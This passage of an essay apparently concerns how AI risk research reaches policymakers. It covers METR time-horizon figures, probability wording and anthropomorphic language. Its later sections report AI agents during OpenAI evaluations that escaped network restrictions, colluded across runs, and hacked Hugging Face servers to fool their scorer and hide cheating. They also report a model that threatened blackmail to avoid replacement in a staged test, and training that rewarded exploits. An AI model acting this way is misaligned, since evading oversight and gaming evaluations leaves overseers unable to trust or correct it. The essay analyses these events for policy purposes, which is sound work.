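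According to the Inquirer, Lovelace, representing the United States, objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The resolution also required an open call with published criteria, which is more than Bengio and colleagues describe for their own writers. But Lovelace was partly right, because although candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest to the UN, the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish these disclosures or explain why the 40 members were chosen over the other candidates. Lovelace also said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies, but this objection is weaker because the panel can't prescribe policy.

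More seriously, both reports may be too close to one school of thought. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other. Two senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel, and Mila reports that several members of its community contributed to the UN report. A government that finds the same warning in both documents should therefore not treat them as two independent opinions.

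Bengio also campaigns on the subject. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" from uncontrolled AI (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). His own organisation, LawZero, also works on one of the approaches to misalignment that the 2026 report calls potentially promising, which is building AI systems that make predictions but don't act as agents. It is one item in a long list, but readers should know about the connection.

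The report is much milder than Bengio's speech to the Council, which is the best evidence that he does not dictate its content. In the February report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". Some of the difference reflects later events, because Bengio told the Council about AI agents that had recently escaped containment and launched cyberattacks they had been instructed not to launch. Reviewers with other views probably also kept the report cautious.

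Reviewers could not broaden the report to assess discrimination or privacy, though, because the team had already limited it to emerging risks. Bengio and colleagues reply that they mean to complement broader assessments such as the UN panel's. That is reasonable if governments read both, but the UN panel has to fit discrimination, privacy and many other subjects into a much shorter document.

### Whether governments use the reports

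There is little evidence that either report has changed a government's decision, though governments have circulated them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, for instance, is a web page that presents the report, names Australia's nominee to the advisory panel and lists the four Australian organisations that contributed. The department also put the second update online. The 2026 edition came out in time for the AI summit in India, and the UN panel offered its report as a common starting point for the talks in Geneva. This shows that officials had access to the reports, but not that they acted on them.

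Assessments may be most useful to people who write briefs and bill analyses, since they need a reliable source and have no time to read 1,451 papers. But an assessment can be out of date when they need it. When staff in California described the blackmail test in their analysis of SB 53 in July 2025, the latest edition dated from January, four months before Anthropic published the result. The first update came out in October, after the bill had become law.

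## What is lost when a finding is simplified

Writers who shorten research for policymakers can argue that qualifications should be cut because readers have little time and each qualification takes up some of their attention. They can say that a rough statement does more good than an exact one if policymakers would skip the exact one.

An official may have only 15 minutes for a paper, and every qualification takes up some of that time, but some take much less than others. The qualification "in software" adds only two words, while an explanation of how researchers averaged their measurements may add a paragraph.

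Some qualifications in a finding are details that a writer can drop and still have a true sentence, but others are conditions without which the claim is false. The sentence "Claude tried to blackmail an engineer over his affair in 84% of runs of a staged test" stays true if the affair is left out, but not if the staged test is. To tell the two kinds apart, a writer can delete the words and check whether the sentence is still true as an ordinary reader would understand it.

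A writer who is short of space can also claim less. "AI models can do much longer software tasks than they could a year ago" is brief and true, and has no numbers to explain. An official who needs a figure can't use it, but it won't mislead her. Simplified findings mostly mislead when they keep a striking number and drop the qualifications it depends on.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces one of the most widely quoted numbers in AI policy, a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

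METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. (For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates.) A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task:

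P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the probability of success, t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is one half.

In METR's November 2026 results, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Suppose an official wants a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The odds of success must then be four to one, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If β is 0.6, a value chosen here for illustration, the difference between the logarithms is 2.31, which means that the task must be 2.31 halvings shorter than the horizon. That is a factor of about 5, and 27 hours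 shrinks to about 5.4. The same curve gives these values:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 13.5 hours | 65% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 35% |

An official who has heard only that AI can do 27-hour tasks might give it a batch of eight-hour tasks and expect it to complete nearly all of them. On this curve, it would fail about a quarter.

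The size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on β and on the type of curve. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The largest of these changes would give the example a 50% horizon of about 17.6 hours and an 80% horizon of about 10.9 hours. So 5.4 hours is only a rough estimate of the 80% horizon. But on any of these curves, the model fails far too often on 27-hour tasks to be relied on, so "half the time" is a condition under the deletion test.

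### What METR says the number does not mean

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people. In January 2026 one of the original study's main authors published a list of misreadings on METR's website (METR, 2026), including the belief that the time horizon is how long an AI system can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

Another misreading is that people can safely delegate any task shorter than the horizon. Some work is only worth automating if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the illustrative curve, the 27-hour model would reach that rate only for tasks of about 18 minutes or less, though the curve isn't reliable that far out. The METR author writes that reliability of 99% or more can't be estimated without much larger and better sets of tasks.

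"Half the time" is slightly ambiguous. It could mean that a model always completes half of the tasks of a given length, or that it has an even chance on each one. According to METR, the truth is in between. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is more useful to a manager than even odds on every task, provided she can learn which tasks the model reliably completes.

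The humans in the comparison are also METR's own testers, who are skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other fields, horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. According to the January note, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

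The number is also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author admits having "no idea" whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

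METR is more confident about the trend, because horizons have grown so much since 2019 that a twofold error in one model's horizon hardly changes the slope. But the estimated trend also depends on the tasks. After adding tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) revised the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Someone who compared the two figures without knowing that the tasks had changed might have concluded that AI progress had just sped up.

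A one-sentence summary doesn't have room for all these details, but it has to keep the success rate and the field. It can leave out how human times were averaged, since the main alternative would raise the averages by only about 25%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. It can also leave out the confidence interval when describing growth over six years, but not when ranking two new models, because their intervals may overlap almost completely.

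### From "length" to "complexity"

In the executive summary of its July 2026 report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave a figure of a doubling every four to seven months, which comes from METR's measure. The panel credited the figure to "one study" and limited it to "the length of certain software tasks". This wording is careful, but it omits the success rate.

Reuters covered the report the same day. In the version The Express Tribune published as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), Reuters wrote that AI's "task complexity is doubling every four to seven months". Reuters omitted that the finding came from a single study and applied only to software, and it changed task length to task complexity.

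Reuters may not have introduced the last of these changes. Under a chart later in the report, the panel itself describes METR's benchmark as measuring "the complexity of software engineering and research tasks". UN News (2026) also wrote that the complexity of tasks had been doubling every few months. The word has some basis, since METR calls the horizon a measure of difficulty and doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. But complexity, unlike hours, has no agreed unit, so a reader can't picture what has doubled or check whether it did.

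Dropping the word "software" does more damage, because it turns a result about one kind of work into a result about AI in general. A health minister who reads that the complexity of tasks AI can do doubles at least twice a year may reasonably expect this to apply to hospitals. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) went further. It explained that METR's chart is about software development, but then described AI as "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months.

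Some retellings specified that the finding was about software. Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* refers to "certain software engineering tasks", and the policy organisation CFG also limits its sentence about METR to software. Neither sentence includes a success rate, though. The newspaper article also says that AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 if the trend continues, but METR had already estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. Without the success rates, a reader can't tell whether the forecast was already out of date or used a stricter standard.

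### The November results and their critics

METR's earlier set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its researchers added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones for the November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025.

Results were weaker on tasks that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with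 "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

The headline of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, mentions the weakness in judgment but omits the success rate. It also overstates the 27-hour horizon by calling it a week. On the illustrative curve, the model would fail at a 40-hour task more often than not. Faisal and Newsroom America both write that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The long-run trend in the original study was six to seven months, so readers of either article would think that progress had barely accelerated. This error makes AI look less alarming, but it is as much an error as "twice as good".

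Sceptics also drop conditions. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's performance on work in their own companies. The horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This seriously challenges the use of METR's chart to predict how soon AI will do ordinary jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, offers some support for this challenge. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

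But METR doesn't present its chart as a measure of ordinary jobs, and it warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that models do worse on messy ones. Naam's figures on the METR side are also estimates that other people derived from a different index of AI capability, not horizons that METR measured. "Wrong as a guide to office work" would be a fair title, but "Wrong" by itself leaves out what the claim is about, as the news stories did.

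### What readers make of "very likely"

A writer who includes a finding's conditions still needs readers to understand them and to keep trusting the source. Psychologists have tested whether readers do both, mostly on subjects other than AI.

The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, and its reports include a table defining this and other probability terms. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each term conveyed. The answers differed significantly from the official definitions, even among people who could look at the table.

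*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers consistently took the terms to mean something closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Someone who reads "very likely" as 70% thinks the scientists have a 30% chance of being wrong, at least three times what they meant. In all the samples, printing the numerical range next to the term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", moved interpretations towards the official meanings and helped readers distinguish between the terms.

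In *Verbal probabilities*, an experiment with 924 people, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) compared several places to put the numerical range for each probability term on the US intelligence agencies' scale. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time without numbers and 66% of the time when the range was in brackets in the text. Putting the ranges in a table that opened with a click, or in a note that appeared when the mouse was over the term, made no substantial difference. This suggests that footnotes and glossaries, which also put the explanation outside the sentence, do little good.

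Many writers also worry that they will lose their readers' trust if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a plain figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration. Others also read a numerical range, or a statement in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. A numerical range therefore seems to reduce trust less than a vague caveat does, and it gives the reader more information.

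### Wording that the evidence supports

The experiments support putting a number directly beside any word for probability. This helps readers a lot, but even with the range in brackets, a third of interpretations in Wintle's experiment were wrong. The writer also needs a number that somebody can defend. METR can give a success rate because it ran the tasks, but nobody has comparable data on the chance of losing control of AI, and a made-up "10–20%" would make a guess look like a measurement. When there is no such data, the writer can say who holds which view and why.

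A condition should be in the same sentence as the claim it limits. The results on tables and pop-up notes suggest this helps, although they concern probability terms and not conditions in general. Including the condition needn't make the sentence much longer. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the success rate, the field and the human time in a single clause, describing a model that succeeds around half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours. Reuters could have written that "the length of software tasks it completes half the time, measured in human working hours, is doubling every four to seven months". This wording has 22 words, compared with ten in the published version.

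Still, the next writer can always cut words from the sentence. The UN panel put "software" next to "tasks", and Reuters removed it. Researchers can make this less likely by supplying a short version that includes the conditions, since a reporter on a deadline may well copy a sentence that is ready to use. They also need to use the same words throughout, unlike the panel, which wrote "length" in one place and "complexity" in another.

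Finally, a summary can state what would change its conclusion. If it reports that horizons are doubling every few months, it can add that the trend covers tasks with checkable answers, and that similar gains on ordinary office work would be a reason to plan for much faster automation. An official then knows which new results to look for. FAS similarly advised policymakers to ask what evidence would change a proposer's mind. This practice has weaker support because none of these experiments tested it. Their participants were also mostly members of the public, who had nothing to decide. A minister's adviser may read more carefully, or may be looking for a sentence that supports a decision the minister has already made.

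## Describing AI behaviour in human terms

A summary can keep every condition and still mislead through its verbs. In late summer 2026, people who followed AI news read that agents had "escaped", "cheated" and made "sacrifices" for one another. (An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, for example by running commands on a computer.) Writers use such words because the alternatives are long and hard to read. But one word can imply several claims, and some are much better supported than others.

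### Output, aim and experience

A sentence about an AI system may describe its output (the text it produced and the commands it ran), its aim (the result its behaviour was directed at), or its experience (what it felt or meant, if anything). Observers can usually settle questions about output by checking logs. They have to infer an aim, but they can test the inference by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the system finds another route to the same result. For example, a chess program that has lost its queen still plays for checkmate, so we can say it is trying to win without a theory of consciousness. There is no accepted test for experience in a machine.

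| Word | What behaviour can show | What the word may also suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The system's actions tend towards one result, even when circumstances change | It wants that result for its own sake |
| Cheat | It gets a passing score in a way the testers ruled out | It knows that it is doing wrong |
| Lie | It produces a false statement because of the effect on whoever reads it | It believes something else and means to deceive |
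| Escape | Its commands reach computers that the operators meant to keep out of reach | It was a captive and wanted to be free |

The word "lie" needs the most care. A chatbot that gives a wrong date has usually just made an error. Calling it a lie, even in the modest sense, requires evidence that the system would have given the right date if the wrong date had not served some purpose.

Even the word "goal" is open to dispute. Shea (2026) argues in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but that these come from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. On this view, an official can accept that an agent was trying to pass a test without accepting that passing mattered to it.

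### The Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI trained and tested agents on cybersecurity tasks. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports several actions that the agents took without a human directing the individual steps. They got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

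Two staff members of METR and a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety group, studied the agents' records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by Cotra (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the scorer, so that they could fool it. Cotra had expected them to be after the answers. The claim that they wanted to fool the scorer is a claim about aim, and the evidence for it is fairly strong, because the agents tried many different methods that all led towards the same result.

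Some of this work required an agent to run an experiment that might make it fail its own task. Cotra calls the agents' behaviour "peer altruism". The output was messages in which agents pressed each other to accept "sacrifices", and several runs that ended early after an agent volunteered. The aim, as far as anyone can infer one, was to give the group information about the scorer, even if the agent's own result suffered. The behaviour can also be described as an experience, in which agents cared about their peers and gave something up for them. The transcripts can't establish that this description is true, since a model trained on human writing may well produce the language of sacrifice whether or not it feels anything.

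Popular accounts often go from describing an AI's output to describing its experience without saying so. For example, the explainer website *The Hugging Face Incident* says that 20 agents "wondered if it was wrong" and three "considered warning humans". Its notes say, more carefully, that in at least twenty transcripts an agent wrote text questioning whether it should take part in the attack or in other cheating or hacking. An agent could write this because the action was wrong, because it was against the rules, or because the scorer might notice.

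### The UN panel's vocabulary

The UN panel published its brief on the incident on 21 September 2026. It describes the danger as capable agents pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions, which it calls misalignment. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that together could leave people unable to control an AI system: its goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. Bengio says that all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The breach was real and unstaged, but it happened while the agents were being evaluated on tasks that required them to break into software. A minister who heard only Bengio's phrase might picture a product that customers were using.

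The brief includes a disclaimer about language, which its critics quote at length. According to the disclaimer, words such as "goal", "seek", "cheat" and "try" are "shorthand for observable, goal-directed behavior" and do not imply humanlike minds or subjective experience. In the terms used above, the panel promises to write only about output and aim. The disclaimer also attributes the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment".

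The press release has no such disclaimer, and its language is stronger. It warns that today's training may give agents "goals of their own", and that agents may "knowingly violate safety instructions" and hide what they did. "Of their own" could mean only that the developer did not intend the goals, or it could mean what Shea denies. Journalists are more likely to read a two-page press release than a brief with definitions. The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026) opens with an AI system that "breaks containment", and later says that two systems "escaped".

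### The critics

Two weeks later, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson criticized the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026). They argue that the panel breaks its own promise about language, and that doing so moves responsibility from the company to the model.

They are partly right on the first charge. Their best example is the panel's statement that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. "Willingly" describes experience, which the disclaimer doesn't cover on any reading. Their other examples are weaker. The panel writes that some of the agents' reasoning "resembles" what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which can be a comparison between two patterns of text. When it describes agents as "recognising a safety conflict", it may mean only that their output mentioned the conflict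 before they went ahead. Still, readers have to remember the disclaimer to read the phrases this way. In the experiments on probability words, explanations outside the sentence did little good, and a disclaimer near the start of a brief is also outside the sentences it explains.

Tucker and colleagues overstate their own case when they write that it is "well-known" that AI systems categorically lack intentions. That depends on what an intention is, and philosophers don't agree. They are right that an agent's written reasoning is not reliable evidence about a mind, but the claim about aim also rests on what the agents did. Cotra reports that in about 7% of the transcripts the agent appeared to run one command while running another.

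The charge about responsibility matters more for policy. Tucker and colleagues argue that the system did not fail, because it "did exactly what it was built to do". They write that harmful shortcuts become the logical route when agents are given a fixed goal, legitimate options are taken away and few rules are enforced. They want governments to treat the incident as a failure of security and oversight, for which the law already has remedies. Dignum had made a similar argument in September in Thinking in Public's *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026), writing that agents "do not escape" and that headlines about escape draw attention away from the people who gave the agents access and permissions.

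There is plenty of evidence of corporate fault. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June (reported in Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). The staff on call then decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

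### Misalignment and fault together

The best reply to the critics is that they are themselves describing misalignment, a gap between what developers intend and what a system does. Dignum uses the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and set no limits on the wish. Alignment researchers have long used the same story to explain their field, and it doesn't require the gold to have a will.

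OpenAI's findings about its training support the same conclusion. Sabin reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use didn't work, and that some were rewarded for it. One agent copied the answer from a program it was meant to recreate, and the training process counted this as a success. So the company's choices helped to produce the misaligned behaviour as well as allowing it.

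The Hugging Face breach happened because of both a weak test environment and agents that broke the rules. A secure environment would probably have protected Hugging Face, though the same agents might still have cheated. If the agents had kept to the rules, there would have been no attack, even in the weak environment. A court can hold a company responsible for a harm that has more than one cause.

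The choice of words still matters because the remedies differ. Officials who hear only about careless security will ask for better isolation of tests, which would not help much once companies sell similar agents to customers who want them connected to the internet. Officials who hear only about misaligned agents may fund research and forget to ask who should compensate Hugging Face. The panel's press release names both problems, calling neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" and agents' misaligned goals the "more insidious and grave concern". The brief also discusses civil liability, although Tucker and colleagues think it dwells too much on the difficulties.

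They also suspect that frightening stories serve as advertising for the models. That may be true of some announcements, but this one came with setbacks for OpenAI. According to Sabin, the company paused some of its work, delayed the release of its Astra model, and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general.

A two-sentence summary for a minister can include both causes: "AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to learn how to fool the program that scored them. OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks earlier but let the tests continue, and its training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour." This summary attributes an aim but no feelings to the agents, and it includes what the company did. Constantin (2026) does nearly the same in the one-line subtitle of *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging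 Face breach*, which describes OpenAI watching models "escaping their sandbox" and letting the evaluation run.

### "Containment" reaches Congress

On 23 July 2026, before most of these details were public, a bipartisan group in Congress responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require leading AI companies to build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Stan's article has the heading "A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face", and one version of the headline for Baeza Garcia's (2026) *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* also included "rogue model". According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the bill's test is whether officials deem a system capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Officials could apply that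 test equally well to a system without motives.

The picture of a rogue machine may still have influenced the choice of remedy. A shutdown switch helps when people want to stop a system and can't. In June, OpenAI's staff had an alert and judged that they did not need to stop. Giving the government the power to order a shutdown would have helped only if somebody had told the government.

"Containment" came next, in a proposed addition to the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill that would have third parties review the safety of AI companies' technology. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the review plan. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September with new language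 on "model containment" because of the incident. Kelley's article appeared on 24 August, two days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports.

"Containment" relies on the same metaphor as "escape", but it is a better word for a law because it describes something the company does rather than something the agents do. A containment clause can therefore put a duty on the company, as Tucker and colleagues would want, but the drafters would have to say what the company must contain. "Escape" might mean that a model copied itself onto someone else's computer, but Sabin describes agents running their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. A clause that covered only copies of the model would miss what happened in July, and one that covered only access to the internet would miss the messages that agents exchanged inside OpenAI's network.

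Whether the clause applied to unreleased models would also matter. OpenAI blames the intrusion mainly on an internal research model, which Constantin notes may fall outside Europe's rules. Lawyers could also argue over California's SB 53, because it exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not attempts to fool the scorer.

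### The blackmail experiments, retold

In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4's output included a blackmail threat to a fictional engineer in most runs of a staged test. Unlike the Hugging Face incident, the experiments had no victim.

The retellings differ mainly in what they add to this. The California committee's staff first wrote that the model acted "as a means of self-preservation", which is a claim about its aim. The experiment partly supports that claim, because the model usually tried blackmail even when the replacement shared its values. But it did so more often when the values differed, which would not be expected if its only aim were to stay in service. The staff later wrote that the model "indicated an intent to blackmail", probably to be cautious about whether any blackmail had taken place. But "intent" attributes a state of mind to the model, and the evidence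 for that was weaker than the evidence for the threat itself.

People who think the danger is exaggerated make the same kind of mistake. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) opens with "the Anthropic model that blackmailed an employee to prevent itself from being replaced", and does not mention there that Anthropic had invented the employee. The omission weakens the essay's argument that neither this case nor the Hugging Face breach is evidence of rogue AI. Archer and Suhendra call language models "plot extenders", which they say continue whatever story the context has begun and can't judge whether it makes sense. The emails in this case, about an affair and an imminent shutdown, strongly suggest a story about blackmail.

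This explanation is an alternative to self-preservation, and it may be right. But a model that was only continuing a story would still send a real threat if it had access to a real email account. The fuller account that Anthropic published in June 2025 doesn't settle which explanation is correct. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it had written that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it had written that it was being tested. That seems to count against the idea that the model was playing along with its testers. But continuing a story could also produce this difference, because a statement that the situation is real changes how the story continues.

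*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, warns against reading too much into such evidence. It compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers reported striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that much of the signing followed the trainers' prompts. The paper argues that work on scheming likewise relies too much on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, lacks clear theory, and too readily describes behaviour in mental terms. It doesn't rule out scheming, but calls for better experiments.

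Their warning applies fully to explanations of why the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted as they did, but less to the record of what they did, since hundreds of transcripts and a real intrusion are more than an anecdote. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, feels that the incident is "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, a judgement that depends heavily on how one interprets the agents' motives. OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), much as Tucker and colleagues blame the lack of legitimate options. Testers could check this explanation by giving similar agents the same tasks in a secure environment, offering half of them a permitted way to give up, and counting how many in each group still try to fool the scorer.

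## Metaphors and analogies for AI

Anyone who writes that an AI agent "escaped" is comparing it to a prisoner, often without noticing. Policymakers also hear AI compared to nuclear weapons, electricity, parrots and black boxes, and each comparison makes some rules seem more natural than others.

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, as in "data is the new oil", without offering an argument. An analogy is an argument that two things alike in some ways are probably alike in another. A precedent is an earlier case that people use as a guide to a new one, as when a judge follows an older ruling.

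Two things can have a lot in common and still make a bad analogy if they don't share whatever produced the result in the first case. International inspectors can check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons, largely because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium that is hard to make and hard to hide. Someone who concludes that inspectors could police AI in the same way has to show that dangerous AI also depends on something hard to make and hard to hide. The fact that both technologies could kill millions of people is a reason to want inspections, but it doesn't show that they would work for AI.

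### How comparisons reach the law

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, describes how comparisons affect policy at five stages, by influencing what engineers build, which academics study the results, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials frame the options, and how courts apply the law. For example, campaigners won support for bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines by stressing the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots". Officials who think of AI as a product tend to turn to product safety law, which can miss dangers that arise while a model is in development.

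The effect of an analogy is easiest to see in court. In the mid-2000s, US judges who heard complaints that search engines were censoring websites tended to compare a search engine to a newspaper's editorial page. American law protects an editor's choice of what to print as free speech, so this comparison favoured the search companies. A comparison with the telephone network, which has to carry everybody's calls, would have favoured the websites that complained.

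LawAI also reports that the US military spent more than a decade describing the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea and air, and that this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The metaphor's influence is harder to prove in this case, because the military had other reasons to want a cyber force.

Under a 1996 law, American internet companies are generally not liable for what their users post. If a court compares a chatbot to a search engine, the company may get some of this protection, but if the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content, the company may be liable for any false statement the chatbot makes.

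The review sorts 55 comparisons into five groups. The table gives one from each.

| What the comparison is about | Example | What it draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Black box | Opacity and loss of control |
| How AI works | Stochastic parrot | Bias and lack of real understanding |
| How people relate to AI | Tool | Reliability and engineering |
| How people use AI | Weapon | Spread, terrorism and the laws of war |
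| AI's side effects | Pollutant | Unreliable information online |

Some of the 55, such as "labor substitute", are literal descriptions, so the number overstates the variety of metaphors. But literal descriptions can influence policy too. LawAI cites research in which policymakers more often defined AI by how closely it matches human performance, while AI researchers more often defined it by technical function. The researchers suggested that defining AI by human performance might direct policy towards future threats.

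### Whether metaphors change people's minds

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city and asked what the city should do. In one version, the reports differed by a single word. Of the readers told that crime was a "beast", 71% proposed more law enforcement, compared with 54% of those told it was a "virus". Hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced them. Most pointed to the crime statistics, which were the same in both reports.

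In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Gerard Steen and colleagues tried to repeat the result in four experiments, adding a version of the report with no metaphor. They found that the metaphor had no effect. Readers came to favour enforcement more whichever version they read, apparently just from reading about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments. They argued that public opinion on crime had shifted since the first study, and that the metaphors still made a difference once they allowed for this.

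So the effect may be real, but it is fragile. Even in the original study, most readers of the "virus" report wanted more enforcement. The participants also knew nothing else about Addison, whereas a legislator usually hears from lobbyists, constituents and party colleagues before voting.

*From tools to thieves* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year. The metaphors people chose helped predict how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. But the survey can't show that changing the metaphor would change people's trust, let alone their views on regulation, because people who already trust AI may simply choose friendlier metaphors.

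Comparisons probably matter more in law than in these experiments. A judge who accepts that a search engine is like a newspaper also accepts that a set of rules about newspapers applies to it, while someone who reads that crime is a beast can soon forget the comparison.

### The nuclear comparison

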